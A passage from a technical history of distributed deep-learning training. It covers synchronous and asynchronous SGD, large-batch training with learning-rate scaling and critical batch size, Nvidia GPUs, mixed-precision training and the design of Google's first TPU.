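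They used synchronous training mainly because it made errors easier to find. A synchronous program gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, and when theirs gave different results, the cause was often a serious bug.

The group wrote its own ring all-reduce, which moved data directly between GPUs where possible instead of copying it through the CPU's memory. Exchanging gradients during one pass through the English training data on 16 GPUs took 23 minutes, down from six hours with the standard OpenMPI library, so training as a whole was 2.5 times as fast. The 16 GPUs together sustained about 50 TFLOP/s, half their rated speed.

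In Deep Speech 2, the time per exchange grew much more with the number of GPUs than the ring formula predicts. Each GPU processed 64 recordings per update, so using 128 GPUs instead of 16 meant an eighth as many updates per pass through the data. The total exchange time fell only 3.3-fold, so each exchange took about 2.4 times as long, while the formula predicts an increase of 6%. Slower links between servers and the larger number of steps probably account for the difference.

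The system could run on 128 GPUs, and each doubling of the number of GPUs nearly halved the time for one pass through the training data. But Amodei and colleagues used only 8 or 16 GPUs, with batches of 512 or 1,024 recordings per update, because larger batches gave worse final results.

OpenAI estimated the training compute at 0.25 petaflop/s-days from chip time and 0.30 by counting operations. The chip-time estimate is more reliable than most of its kind because it assumes 50% utilisation, which matches the measurement by the group that trained the network. The operation count assumes 98 million multiply-adds for each 20 milliseconds of audio and 20 passes through 12,000 hours of speech.

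### The case against stale gradients

Google had relied on asynchronous training since DistBelief. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2016) measured how stale the gradients became. In a run with 40 workers (machines that compute gradients), gradients were on average 14.5 updates out of date for the network's last layer and 39 for its first. The delay is longest for the first layer because a worker reads that layer's weights at the start of the forward pass and finishes computing its gradient at the end of the backward pass.

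To see how old gradients affect accuracy, the Google team deliberately used them to train a small network on MNIST. The error rose from 0.36% with fresh gradients to 0.47% with an average delay of 20 updates and 0.79% with an average delay of 50. With delays above about 15, training often failed unless the team introduced the delay gradually. With delays of 20 or more, they also had to lower the initial learning rate.

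Synchronous training avoids stale gradients, but every update must wait for the slowest worker. With 100 workers, the first 98 gradients arrived within two seconds in 80% of updates, but all 100 arrived within that time in only 30% of updates. The longest wait was 310 seconds. Machines in a shared data centre can be slow because their hardware is failing or other programs are using them.

Chen and colleagues therefore added backup workers. With N + b workers, the parameter server updates the weights as soon as any N gradients have arrived and discards the last b. Discarding more gradients shortens the wait but leaves fewer images for each update, so training needs more updates. When they doubled N from 50 to 100, the number of updates fell from 137,500 to 76,200. They estimated from these figures that 100 machines would train fastest if the server waited for 96 and ignored 4.

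They then compared this method with asynchronous training on Inception, Google's image-recognition network. The synchronous runs reached about half a percentage point higher accuracy at each worker count. They took 3 hours longer with 53 workers, but 6 hours less with 106 and 18 hours less with 212. On PixelCNN, which generates images, asynchronous training on 8 or 16 workers gave worse results than training on a single worker.

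Most of the benefit probably came from synchronous training. Abadi and colleagues found that, with 50 workers, backup workers improved speed by at most 9.5% after accounting for the extra machines. GPUs also made waiting for slow workers more practical. A run that needed thousands of CPU machines in 2012 needed at most a few hundred GPUs, and with fewer machines, one is less likely to be very slow.

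### What TensorFlow made routine

Both Google papers used TensorFlow, which replaced DistBelief and which Google released publicly in 2015. In DistBelief, the training method was part of the parameter server's C++ code, and most users were not comfortable changing it. In TensorFlow, a user writes the whole calculation, including the weight updates, in a language such as Python. TensorFlow represents the calculation as a graph of operations, with arrays of numbers passing from one operation to the next.

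This representation lets TensorFlow automate much of the work that earlier groups did by hand. TensorFlow derives the backward pass from the forward pass. If the user assigns two connected operations to different GPUs or servers, it adds the commands to send data between them. It uses Nvidia's cuDNN routines for convolution. It can also save the weights regularly, so that a run can resume after a machine fails. Users can switch between asynchronous training, synchronous training and backup workers without changing the underlying system. MXNet, another program of the time, offered parameter servers with GPU support, but its users could not change the server code as easily.

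TensorFlow spread quickly. By May 2016, more than 60 teams at Google had used it, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times.

TensorFlow still kept the weights on parameter servers, and communicating with them still took time. In a test with 100 MB of weights on 16 servers, the time to fetch the weights and send back an update rose from 147 milliseconds with one worker to 613 with a hundred. An Inception run on 200 GPUs processed 2,300 images per second, but each added GPU contributed less than the one before. All-reduce was still under investigation. Users also had to decide how to divide a network among machines, because Google had not yet found automatic rules that worked well for most users.

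### Xception and Google's translation system

Google's larger runs of 2016 used TensorFlow and, despite the results of Chen and colleagues, mostly asynchronous training. Chollet (2016) used both synchronous and asynchronous training for *Xception*, an image-recognition network that filters each channel of an image separately and then combines the channels. This makes better use of the network's weights than ordinary convolution does. On ImageNet, he trained it synchronously for the best accuracy, which took about three days on 60 K80 GPUs. On JFT, Google's internal set of 350 million images, he trained it asynchronously to save time, and it still took over a month.

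OpenAI's estimate is for the JFT run:

60 GPUs × 8.5 TFLOP/s × 30 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 petaflop/s-days

Chollet stopped training before the network had finished improving. He thought it would need three months or more, which by the same calculation is at least 15 petaflop/s-days. He trained four networks on JFT, two versions of Xception and two of the older Inception V3, so the whole comparison took about 20 petaflop/s-days. Xception did better than Inception V3 with slightly fewer weights and the same hardware, so the improvement came from its design.

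The estimate may be double what it should be, because Google may have counted GPU chips instead of cards. A K80 card has two chips, and 8.5 TFLOP/s is roughly the rating for both together. The same doubt applies to the translation system, which also used K80s.

To train that system, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) combined both kinds of parallelism in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They spread each copy of the network over eight GPUs, with different layers on different GPUs, and trained 12 copies asynchronously, using 96 GPUs in all. Splitting the layers this way restricted the design, because a layer that reads a sentence in both directions must finish both before the next layer can start. If every layer had read in both directions, only two of each copy's eight GPUs could have run at once, so the team made only the first layer do so.

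The published English-to-French model took about six days of ordinary training and three more of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for better translations. This second stage raised the BLEU score but did not improve human ratings. OpenAI counted all nine days:

96 GPUs × 8.5 TFLOP/s × 9 days × 0.33 ≈ 2.4 petaflop/s-days

The guessed multiplier of about 32 for the production model raised this to 79. Without it, the figure is about 2.5, allowing for rounding.

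Wu and colleagues wrote only that they trained production models for more steps. Their English-to-French model trained for 2 million steps of 128 sentence pairs from a set of 36 million, which is about seven passes, not the ten OpenAI assumed. Training 32 times as much on the same 96 GPUs would have taken more than nine months, and Google would have needed about 900 GPUs to finish within a month. The team usually trained about ten copies at once, which suggests that 79 is too high, although Google may have used more hardware for production than the paper describes.

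At 2.5 petaflop/s-days, the translation system's published experiment fits OpenAI's range of 0.1 to 10 for 2014 to 2016, while the production estimate of 79 is far above it. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate trend of unusually large models that begins in late 2015 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 46 petaflop/s-days. The production estimate would place the system in that group, but the published experiment used only about a twentieth of the compute at which the trend begins.

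## Batch size: why more GPUs stopped helping, and what changed by 2017

Baidu trained Deep Speech 2 on at most 16 GPUs because larger batches gave worse results. OpenAI cited such "diminishing returns on data parallelism" as the reason larger runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016. In 2017 a Facebook team trained an image-recognition network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of accuracy, mainly by changing the learning rate.

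### Less work per GPU, or a larger batch

A group that adds GPUs to a data-parallel run can either keep the batch size fixed and give each GPU fewer examples, or keep the number of examples per GPU fixed and let the batch grow.

Giving each GPU fewer examples soon leaves it waiting for gradients from other servers. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. With 32 images on a P100 GPU, the backward pass takes 0.12 seconds. To combine gradients, each server has to send about 200 MB, which takes 0.03 seconds over the team's 50-gigabit Ethernet. With one image per GPU, the backward pass would take 0.004 seconds at best, but the transfer would still take 0.03 seconds.

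A larger batch keeps the GPUs busy, but each extra example improves the update less. Suppose the gradient for one weight, averaged over all the training data, is 1, and the gradients for single examples have a standard deviation of 30. The average over a batch of B examples then has a typical error of 30/√B. With 100 examples the error is 3, so the update often moves the weight in the wrong direction. With 900 examples the error is 1, and with 10,000 it is 0.3. Going from 10,000 to 90,000 examples reduces it to 0.1, but the update already pointed in nearly the right direction, so the run does nine times as much arithmetic per update and still needs almost as many updates.

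### The generalisation gap

Large batches also seemed to make networks worse at recognising new examples. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on images or speech, once with batches of 256 and once with a tenth of the training set in each batch (5,000 or 6,000 images for the image datasets). They trained each network until its loss stopped improving. Both batch sizes gave about the same accuracy on the training data, but the large batches lowered test accuracy on all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Researchers call this difference the generalisation gap.

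Keskar and colleagues blamed sharp minima, which are solutions where the loss rises steeply if the weights change slightly. They searched a small region around each solution for the highest loss. By their measure, the loss rose by 1% to 30% around the small-batch solutions and by 205% to 925% around the large-batch ones. Test data give a slightly different loss from training data, so a solution at a sharp minimum may fit the test data badly. The researchers suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

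Sharpness is a questionable measure, however. In many networks, one can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the outputs, by multiplying the weights leading into a neuron by a constant and dividing those leading out by the same constant. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry credit this objection to Dinh and colleagues and offer another explanation. A batch of 5,000 gives only about a twentieth as many updates per epoch as a batch of 256. In their experiments, the weights' distance from their starting values grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so large-batch runs ended before their weights had moved as far as those in small-batch runs.

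To test this, they trained networks with batches of 4,096 and added three changes, one after another:

1. They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, which keeps the random part of each update about the same size.
2. They changed batch normalisation, a method that rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch. Their version computes these statistics over groups of 128 examples, which they call ghost batches.
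3. They trained for as many updates as the small-batch run, which meant up to 32 times as many epochs.

The table gives accuracy on test images, with each change added to the ones before it.

| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost batches | More updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
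| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

On these networks, the first two changes closed between 55% and 90% of the gap without extra compute. Making more updates closed practically all of the rest but removed the reason for using large batches. A run with 32 times as many epochs needs 32 times the compute and makes as many updates as the small-batch run, so it would finish no sooner even with unlimited GPUs.

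### ImageNet in one hour

Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs whatever the batch size. Their baseline, with 8 GPUs and batches of 256, took 29 hours and about 450,000 updates. With 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192, training took one hour and about 14,000 updates, so each update had to improve the model as much as 32 baseline updates.

They relied on the linear scaling rule: when the batch size grows k-fold, multiply the learning rate by k. Krizhevsky had used the same rule in his eight-GPU experiments of 2014, with some loss of accuracy at the largest batch size. To see why the rule might hold, compare k small updates with a single large one that uses the same examples. If g₁ to g_k are the average gradients of the small batches, the weights after the small updates are

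w − α(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

and after the large update, with learning rate α′, they are

w − α′(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)/k

The two results are equal if α′ = kα and the gradients are the same in both cases. The gradients differ slightly, because the small-batch run computes each one after the previous update has changed the weights. So the rule is a good approximation only while the gradient changes little over k updates.

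Under the same condition, the linear rule also keeps the noise the same. Over k small updates, random errors partly cancel and add up to √k times the error of one update. In the large update, averaging divides the error by √k and the higher learning rate multiplies it by k, which again gives √k. Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule instead matches the noise of one small update, so over an epoch the weights move a shorter distance along the true gradient than under the linear rule.

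The approximation is worst at the start of training, when the network changes quickly. Facebook's solution was gradual warm-up, which begins with the small-batch learning rate of 0.1 and raises it by an equal amount at each update until it reaches 3.2 after five epochs. The team compared this with two alternatives: starting at 3.2 immediately, and constant warm-up, which stays at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumps to 3.2. These are the average top-1 errors over five runs:

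| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1, unchanged | None | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57, square-root rule | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, linear rule | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, linear rule | Constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, linear rule | Gradual | 23.74% |

Constant warm-up did worse than no warm-up because the error shot up when the learning rate jumped and never fully recovered. With gradual warm-up, the large batch's error was only 0.14 percentage points higher than the small batch's, little more than the variation between runs. After about 20 epochs, their training errors were also close. This suggests that the earlier drops in accuracy on ImageNet came mostly from difficulty in training, and much less from large batches tending to find solutions that generalise badly.

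Two other details helped. The team computed batch normalisation over the 32 images on each GPU, much like Hoffer and colleagues' ghost batches. They also chose starting values so that each block of layers initially passed its input through unchanged, which lowered the large-batch error from 24.11% to 23.74%.

Accuracy stayed about the same for batches from 64 to 8,192 images. The error rose to 24.79% at 16,384, and training failed with batches larger than 65,536. For the largest batches, the team simulated more GPUs on a single server by adding up the gradients from several passes before each update. They repeated the experiment with 6.8 million training images, about five times as many, and the error began to rise at about the same batch size. Networks trained with batches of up to 8,192 also worked equally well as a starting point for detecting objects in photographs.

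The one-hour run used no more compute than the 29-hour one. Assuming about 10 TFLOP/s per GPU and 33% utilisation, it used roughly 0.035 petaflop/s-days, which is within OpenAI's range for 2012 to 2014. Large batches raised the limit on training compute because a group could now keep 256 GPUs working on one network for as long as it wanted. A month-long run at the same speed would use about 25 petaflop/s-days.

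### Layer-wise learning rates and the 15-minute run

Part of the remaining difficulty was that all layers shared one learning rate. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) compared the norm of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) with the norm of its gradient. The weight norm was 5.76 times the gradient norm in the first convolutional layer and 1,345 times the gradient norm in one of the fully connected layers. With a learning rate of 1, a single update would change the weights by 17% in the convolutional layer and by 0.07% in the fully connected layer. A rate that suits the fully connected layer could therefore make the convolutional layer unstable.

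Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own learning rate:

rate for a layer = η × (size of its weights) / (size of its gradient)

Here η is a constant below 1. In this basic form, every layer's weights change by the same fraction at each update. According to the survey *A Hitchhiker's Guide On Distributed Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), batch normalisation had already cut AlexNet's loss of accuracy at a batch size of 8,000 from 14% to 2.2%, and LARS made batches of up to 64,000 possible with little loss of accuracy. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) traces the influence of LARS to LAMB, a later method for training large Transformers.

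Other groups soon beat Facebook's time. Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 in 15 minutes at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. They compared their run with earlier ones of 90 epochs:

| Hardware | Batch size | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 P100 GPUs | 256 | 29 hours | 75.3% |
| 256 P100 GPUs (Facebook) | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% |
| 720 Intel Xeon Phi processors | 11,520 | 62 minutes | 75.0% |
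| 1,600 Intel Xeon CPUs | 16,000 | 31 minutes | 75.3% |
| 1,024 P100 GPUs (Preferred Networks) | 32,768 | 15 minutes | 74.9% |

Akiba and colleagues started from Facebook's procedure but found it hard to keep training stable in the first epochs. They began with RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, and gradually switched to SGD. They also used half the learning rate given by the linear rule for the first 40 epochs. The 1,024 GPUs ran at 70% of the speed they would have reached without communication.

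They described 74.9% as comparable to earlier results, and it is comparable to most of those in the table. But Facebook's procedure, which they had built on, reached 76.4% with small batches. Accuracy with the batch of 32,768 was about 1.5 percentage points lower than that, roughly ten times the drop at 8,192.

Training time also depends on how much accuracy a group will accept. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (2017) reports 74.1% accuracy on Intel processors after only 50 epochs with batches of 8,192. This took 70 minutes on 256 servers and 49 minutes on 512, so doubling the servers without enlarging the batch made training only 1.4 times as fast. By March 2019, *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* reported training ResNet-50 in 74.7 seconds.

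### The gradient noise scale

These experiments established what worked on ImageNet but gave no way to predict the limit for another task. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a number that does, the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

noise scale = (sum of the variances of single-example gradients over all weights) / (squared size of the true gradient)

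For the single weight in the earlier example, this is 30²/1², or 900. With the best learning rate for each batch size B, the progress from one update is

maximum progress / (1 + noise scale/B)

A batch of 100 therefore makes 10% of the maximum progress, a batch of 900 makes 50%, and a batch of 10,000 makes 92%. The best learning rate follows the same formula. It grows in proportion to the batch size, as in the linear rule, while the batch is much smaller than the noise scale. For larger batches it levels off, so the linear rule gives a rate that is too high.

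For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates needed with extremely large batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small ones. Dividing E_min by S_min gives the critical batch size, at which the run needs twice the minimum of both. If S_min is 10,000 and E_min is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000:

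| Batch size | Updates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

If the number of GPUs grows with the batch size and communication takes no time, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 makes training 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times as much compute. A further increase to 10,000 makes training only 1.8 times as fast as it was at 1,000, and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

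Measuring the noise scale takes little extra computation in data-parallel training, because each GPU already computes a gradient from its own few examples and all-reduce averages these gradients over the whole batch. Noise makes the small-batch gradients larger on average than the full-batch gradient, and the amount of noise can be estimated from the difference in size. McCandlish and colleagues compared this estimate with critical batch sizes found by training at many batch sizes. Their tasks included Dota, a computer game that OpenAI was training agents to play.

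| Task | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on house numbers | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| MNIST | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting words in news text | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The last two rows count tokens (words or pieces of words) and game observations. The estimate is off by a factor of 20 for the autoencoder and 10 for Dota, but it separates tasks that can use thousands of examples per batch from those that can use millions. This range supports OpenAI's qualification that the limits on training compute had risen "at least for some applications".

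The noise scale grows during training because the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly constant. This probably explains why warm-up helps. Early in ImageNet training, the critical batch size is about 1,000, so the best learning rate for a batch of 8,192 is well below what the linear rule gives.

The formula fits Facebook's result less well. With a critical batch size of 15,000, a run with batches of 8,192 should need about 50% more epochs than one with batches of 256, but the team trained both for 90 epochs and got nearly the same result. The small-batch run may have reached its final accuracy before the 90 epochs ended. McCandlish and colleagues noted that their ImageNet figure was lower than others had found, and that they had not used techniques such as LARS.

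### How far large batches help on different tasks

Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google (2018) tested the limit on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training method. For each batch size, they retuned the learning rate and other settings, and counted the updates needed to reach a fixed error on examples outside the training set.

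Every time, doubling the batch at first halved the number of updates needed, then helped less, and finally made no difference. Depending on the task, the halving stopped at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192, and all gains ended between about 512 and 65,536.

The largest useful batch size depended more on the network and training method than on the dataset. ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than a version of VGG on the same images. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the proportional gains ended at a batch size of 16 with plain SGD but at 256 with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next ones. Part of the limit before 2016 may therefore have come from the networks and training methods in use rather than from data parallelism itself.

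Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily make a network worse, and they traced much of the disagreement to how earlier groups had set up their comparisons. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, which favours the size it was chosen for. Comparing runs after the same number of epochs favours small batches, because they make more updates, while comparing them after the same number of updates favours large batches, because they process more examples.

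Large batches sometimes needed extra protection against overfitting. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 reached the target error within the allowed training time only with label smoothing, which trains the network to assign the correct label slightly less than full probability. Neither the linear rule nor the square-root rule gave the best learning rate on every task, so a group that wanted to use more GPUs on a new task still had to search for good settings.

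### Critical batch size in language models

Language models now train on batches of millions of tokens, and recent work has revised both the noise scale and the linear rule. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. They trained saved copies from different points in training for another 2 billion tokens, trying several batch sizes on each. The critical size was the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss.

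The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for models with both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The gradient noise scale underestimated this size by several orders of magnitude, although it had worked well on a small language model in 2018. Its derivation assumes plain SGD and a loss that curves equally in all directions, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight.

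Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size grew. The model reached a slightly lower loss than in the original run, with 43% fewer updates. This method raises both the batch size and the learning rate, whereas Facebook's warm-up raised only the learning rate.

The amount of training data seems to matter much more than the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which D is the number of training tokens:

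critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 1 billion tokens the formula gives about 390,000, and for 152 billion about 4.1 million. The number of GPUs that can usefully share a batch therefore grows more slowly than the training data. For OLMo's planned 600 billion tokens the formula gives 7.9 million, about half of the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the formula describes a whole run, including the early part when only small batches work well. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the effect of batch size on the number of updates depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

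With Adam, the best learning rate grows more slowly than the linear rule predicts. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, a batch four times as large halves that size, so the average step doubles at the same learning rate. Doubling the rate as well makes the step four times as large, which is the increase the linear rule is meant to produce. The rate therefore needs to grow only with the square root of the batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate grew as the 0.56 power of the batch size, close to the square root. With the rate tuned this way, the loss was almost the same for batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

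McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller batch always makes better use of the data. More recent work questions this. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model, and notes that the cost of experiments has limited research on the latter. Under the formula in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, the optimal batch size can be greater than one, so a batch can also be too small.

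## 2015 to 2017: chips and links built for neural networks

Large batches let researchers use more chips on one network, and over the same years the chips and the links between them improved. AlexNet was trained on cards made for video games. In May 2017 Nvidia announced a GPU with circuits for the matrix multiplications in neural networks, and Google announced a training chip that did little besides those multiplications.

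### Nvidia's cards from the GTX 580 to the V100

The table lists Nvidia cards that researchers used for training in this period. Single precision means 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for training at the time.

| Card | Year | Single-precision speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 TFLOP/s | 3 GB | 192 GB/s |
| K40 | 2013 | 5.0 TFLOP/s | 12 GB | 288 GB/s |
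| K80 (two chips) | 2014 | 8.7 TFLOP/s | 24 GB | 480 GB/s |
| Titan X | 2015 | 6 TFLOP/s | 12 GB | 336 GB/s |
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 TFLOP/s | 16 GB | 732 GB/s |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 16 GB | 900 GB/s |

The speeds for the K40, K80, P100 and V100 assume that each chip runs at its highest clock rate. At its base clock, a K40 reaches only 4.3 TFLOP/s, close to the 4.2 that OpenAI used in its estimates.

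Single-precision speed rose tenfold from the GTX 580 to the V100 in under seven years, doubling about every two years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its own memory, rose less than fivefold. A V100 therefore has to do about twice as much arithmetic as a GTX 580 on each number it fetches to keep its cores busy.

The P100 brought the largest single improvement in bandwidth. On earlier cards, memory chips surrounded the GPU and exchanged 384 bits with it at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016), the P100 has stacks of memory in the same package as the GPU, with a connection 4,096 bits wide.

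### Half precision and NVLink

The P100 also introduced fast half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16-bit numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold a fraction, which sets its precision. Single precision has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, while half precision has 5 and 10. Each single-precision core on a P100 can do two half-precision operations at once, which doubles the card's rated speed to 21.2 TFLOP/s. Half-precision numbers also take half as much memory and half as long to transfer.

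NVLink connects GPUs in the same server directly and is much faster than the PCI Express bus. Each P100 has four NVLink connections, each carrying 20 GB per second in each direction. Nvidia advertises the total for both directions, 160 GB per second. The V100 has six faster connections, for a total of 300 GB per second.

Eight GPUs need 0.07 seconds to average AlexNet's gradients by ring all-reduce over links of 6 GB per second. One NVLink connection per GPU would cut this to 0.02 seconds, or to 0.01 seconds at half precision. But NVLink did not extend beyond the server. Nvidia's machine for deep learning, the DGX-1, had eight P100s, so a group that wanted more GPUs still had to connect servers by Ethernet or InfiniBand.

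### Tensor cores

The V100's tensor cores are circuits that each multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add the result to a third. This takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, and a tensor core does it in one clock tick. NVIDIA (2017) gives the V100 640 tensor cores and a top clock rate of 1.53 billion ticks per second:

640 × 128 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 TFLOP/s

That is 12 times the P100's single-precision speed and 6 times its half-precision speed. A tensor core multiplies half-precision matrices but can add up the products in single precision, so rounding errors do not build up over a long sum.

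Actual training sped up much less. According to Nvidia's own figures, reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100*, the V100 was 2.4 times as fast as the P100 at training ResNet-50. Tensor cores speed up only matrix arithmetic. Other steps, such as batch normalisation, depend mostly on memory bandwidth, which had risen by just 23%.

### Training with half-precision numbers

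To use tensor cores, researchers had to train in half precision without losing accuracy. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described a method that they had developed at Baidu and Nvidia. (Later papers often cite it under the name of Paulius Micikevicius of Nvidia, who contributed equally with Narang.) Each update has four steps:

1. Keep a master copy of the weights in single precision, and round it to half precision for use in this update.
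2. Run the forward pass in half precision and multiply the loss by a constant, such as 8.
3. Run the backward pass in half precision. By the chain rule, every gradient comes out multiplied by the same constant.
4. Convert the gradients to single precision, divide them by the constant and update the master copy.

The master copy is necessary because updates are often tiny compared with the weights. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and each update should add 0.0003, the result rounds back to 1 every time. After a thousand updates the weight should be 1.3, but it is still 1. In single precision, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.0000001 apart, so the updates add up correctly.

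An update can also be too small for half precision to represent. Anything much below 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, becomes zero. In a Mandarin speech recogniser, about 5% of the gradients were below this limit even before the program multiplied them by the learning rate. When Narang and colleagues trained this network without a master copy, its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms, but with one it matched that of single-precision training.

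Loss scaling multiplies the loss to protect small gradients during the backward pass. The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without it, because gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ mattered but became zero in half precision. Multiplying the loss by 8 (2³) moved them just into the range that half precision can represent, and the detector scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in single precision.

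The group trained six ImageNet networks in mixed precision, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-50, without changing the learning rate or any other setting. The networks' accuracy ranged from 0.01 percentage points below the single-precision result to 0.28 above it. Two speech recognisers made 5% to 10% fewer errors in mixed precision. Narang and colleagues suggested that rounding may reduce overfitting, but chance is also a plausible explanation, since their translation results varied noticeably between runs with the same settings.

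The master copy raises the memory needed for weights by half, because the program stores six bytes per weight instead of four. But layer outputs take up most of the memory in training, and their size halves, so total memory use also falls by roughly half.

Language-model developers now often use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as single precision. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this makes loss scaling unnecessary. Developers still need a master copy, because bfloat16 has only 7 fraction bits and loses small updates even more easily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single-precision copy for long training runs.

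### Why Google built the first TPU

Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would benefit could run on spare servers at almost no cost. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) attributes Google's change of plan to a 2013 projection that speech-recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to do if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company started an urgent project to build a chip for running such networks, and bought GPUs to train them. It aimed for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost. The team designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, and Google used it from 2015.

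*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) gives three reasons why specialized chips suit neural networks. The networks tolerate low precision, consist mostly of a few operations such as matrix multiplication, and do not need much of the hardware that makes CPUs fast on ordinary programs. Control logic takes up only 2% of the first TPU's area.

The chip calculates with 8-bit whole numbers, from −128 to 127. To convert weights between −1 and 1, for example, software can multiply them by 127 and round. A weight of 0.30 becomes 38, which stands for 0.299. Such small errors rarely change a trained network's answers. An 8-bit multiplication needs about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, so Google could fit 65,536 multiply-add units on the chip, compared with 2,496 on each chip of a K80. At 700 million clock ticks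 per second, the Google chip's units can do 92 trillion operations per second.

Google trained its networks on other hardware and then copied the finished weights to the first TPU, which did not train networks by gradient descent. With 8-bit weights in this range, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase the update of 0.0003 in the earlier example.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

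The multiply-add units form a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 cells that each hold one weight. Inputs move left to right and partial sums move top to bottom, one cell per clock cycle.

A 2 × 2 array works the same way. Suppose it processes two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The first number of each example enters the top row from the left. The second number enters the bottom row one tick later, so it meets the partial sum coming down from the top row.

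| Tick | Top left, weight 5 | Top right, weight 6 | Bottom left, weight 7 | Bottom right, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | Idle |
| 3 | Idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | Idle | Idle | Idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The finished sums leave the bottom row. They are 19 and 22 for the first example, and 43 and 50 for the second.

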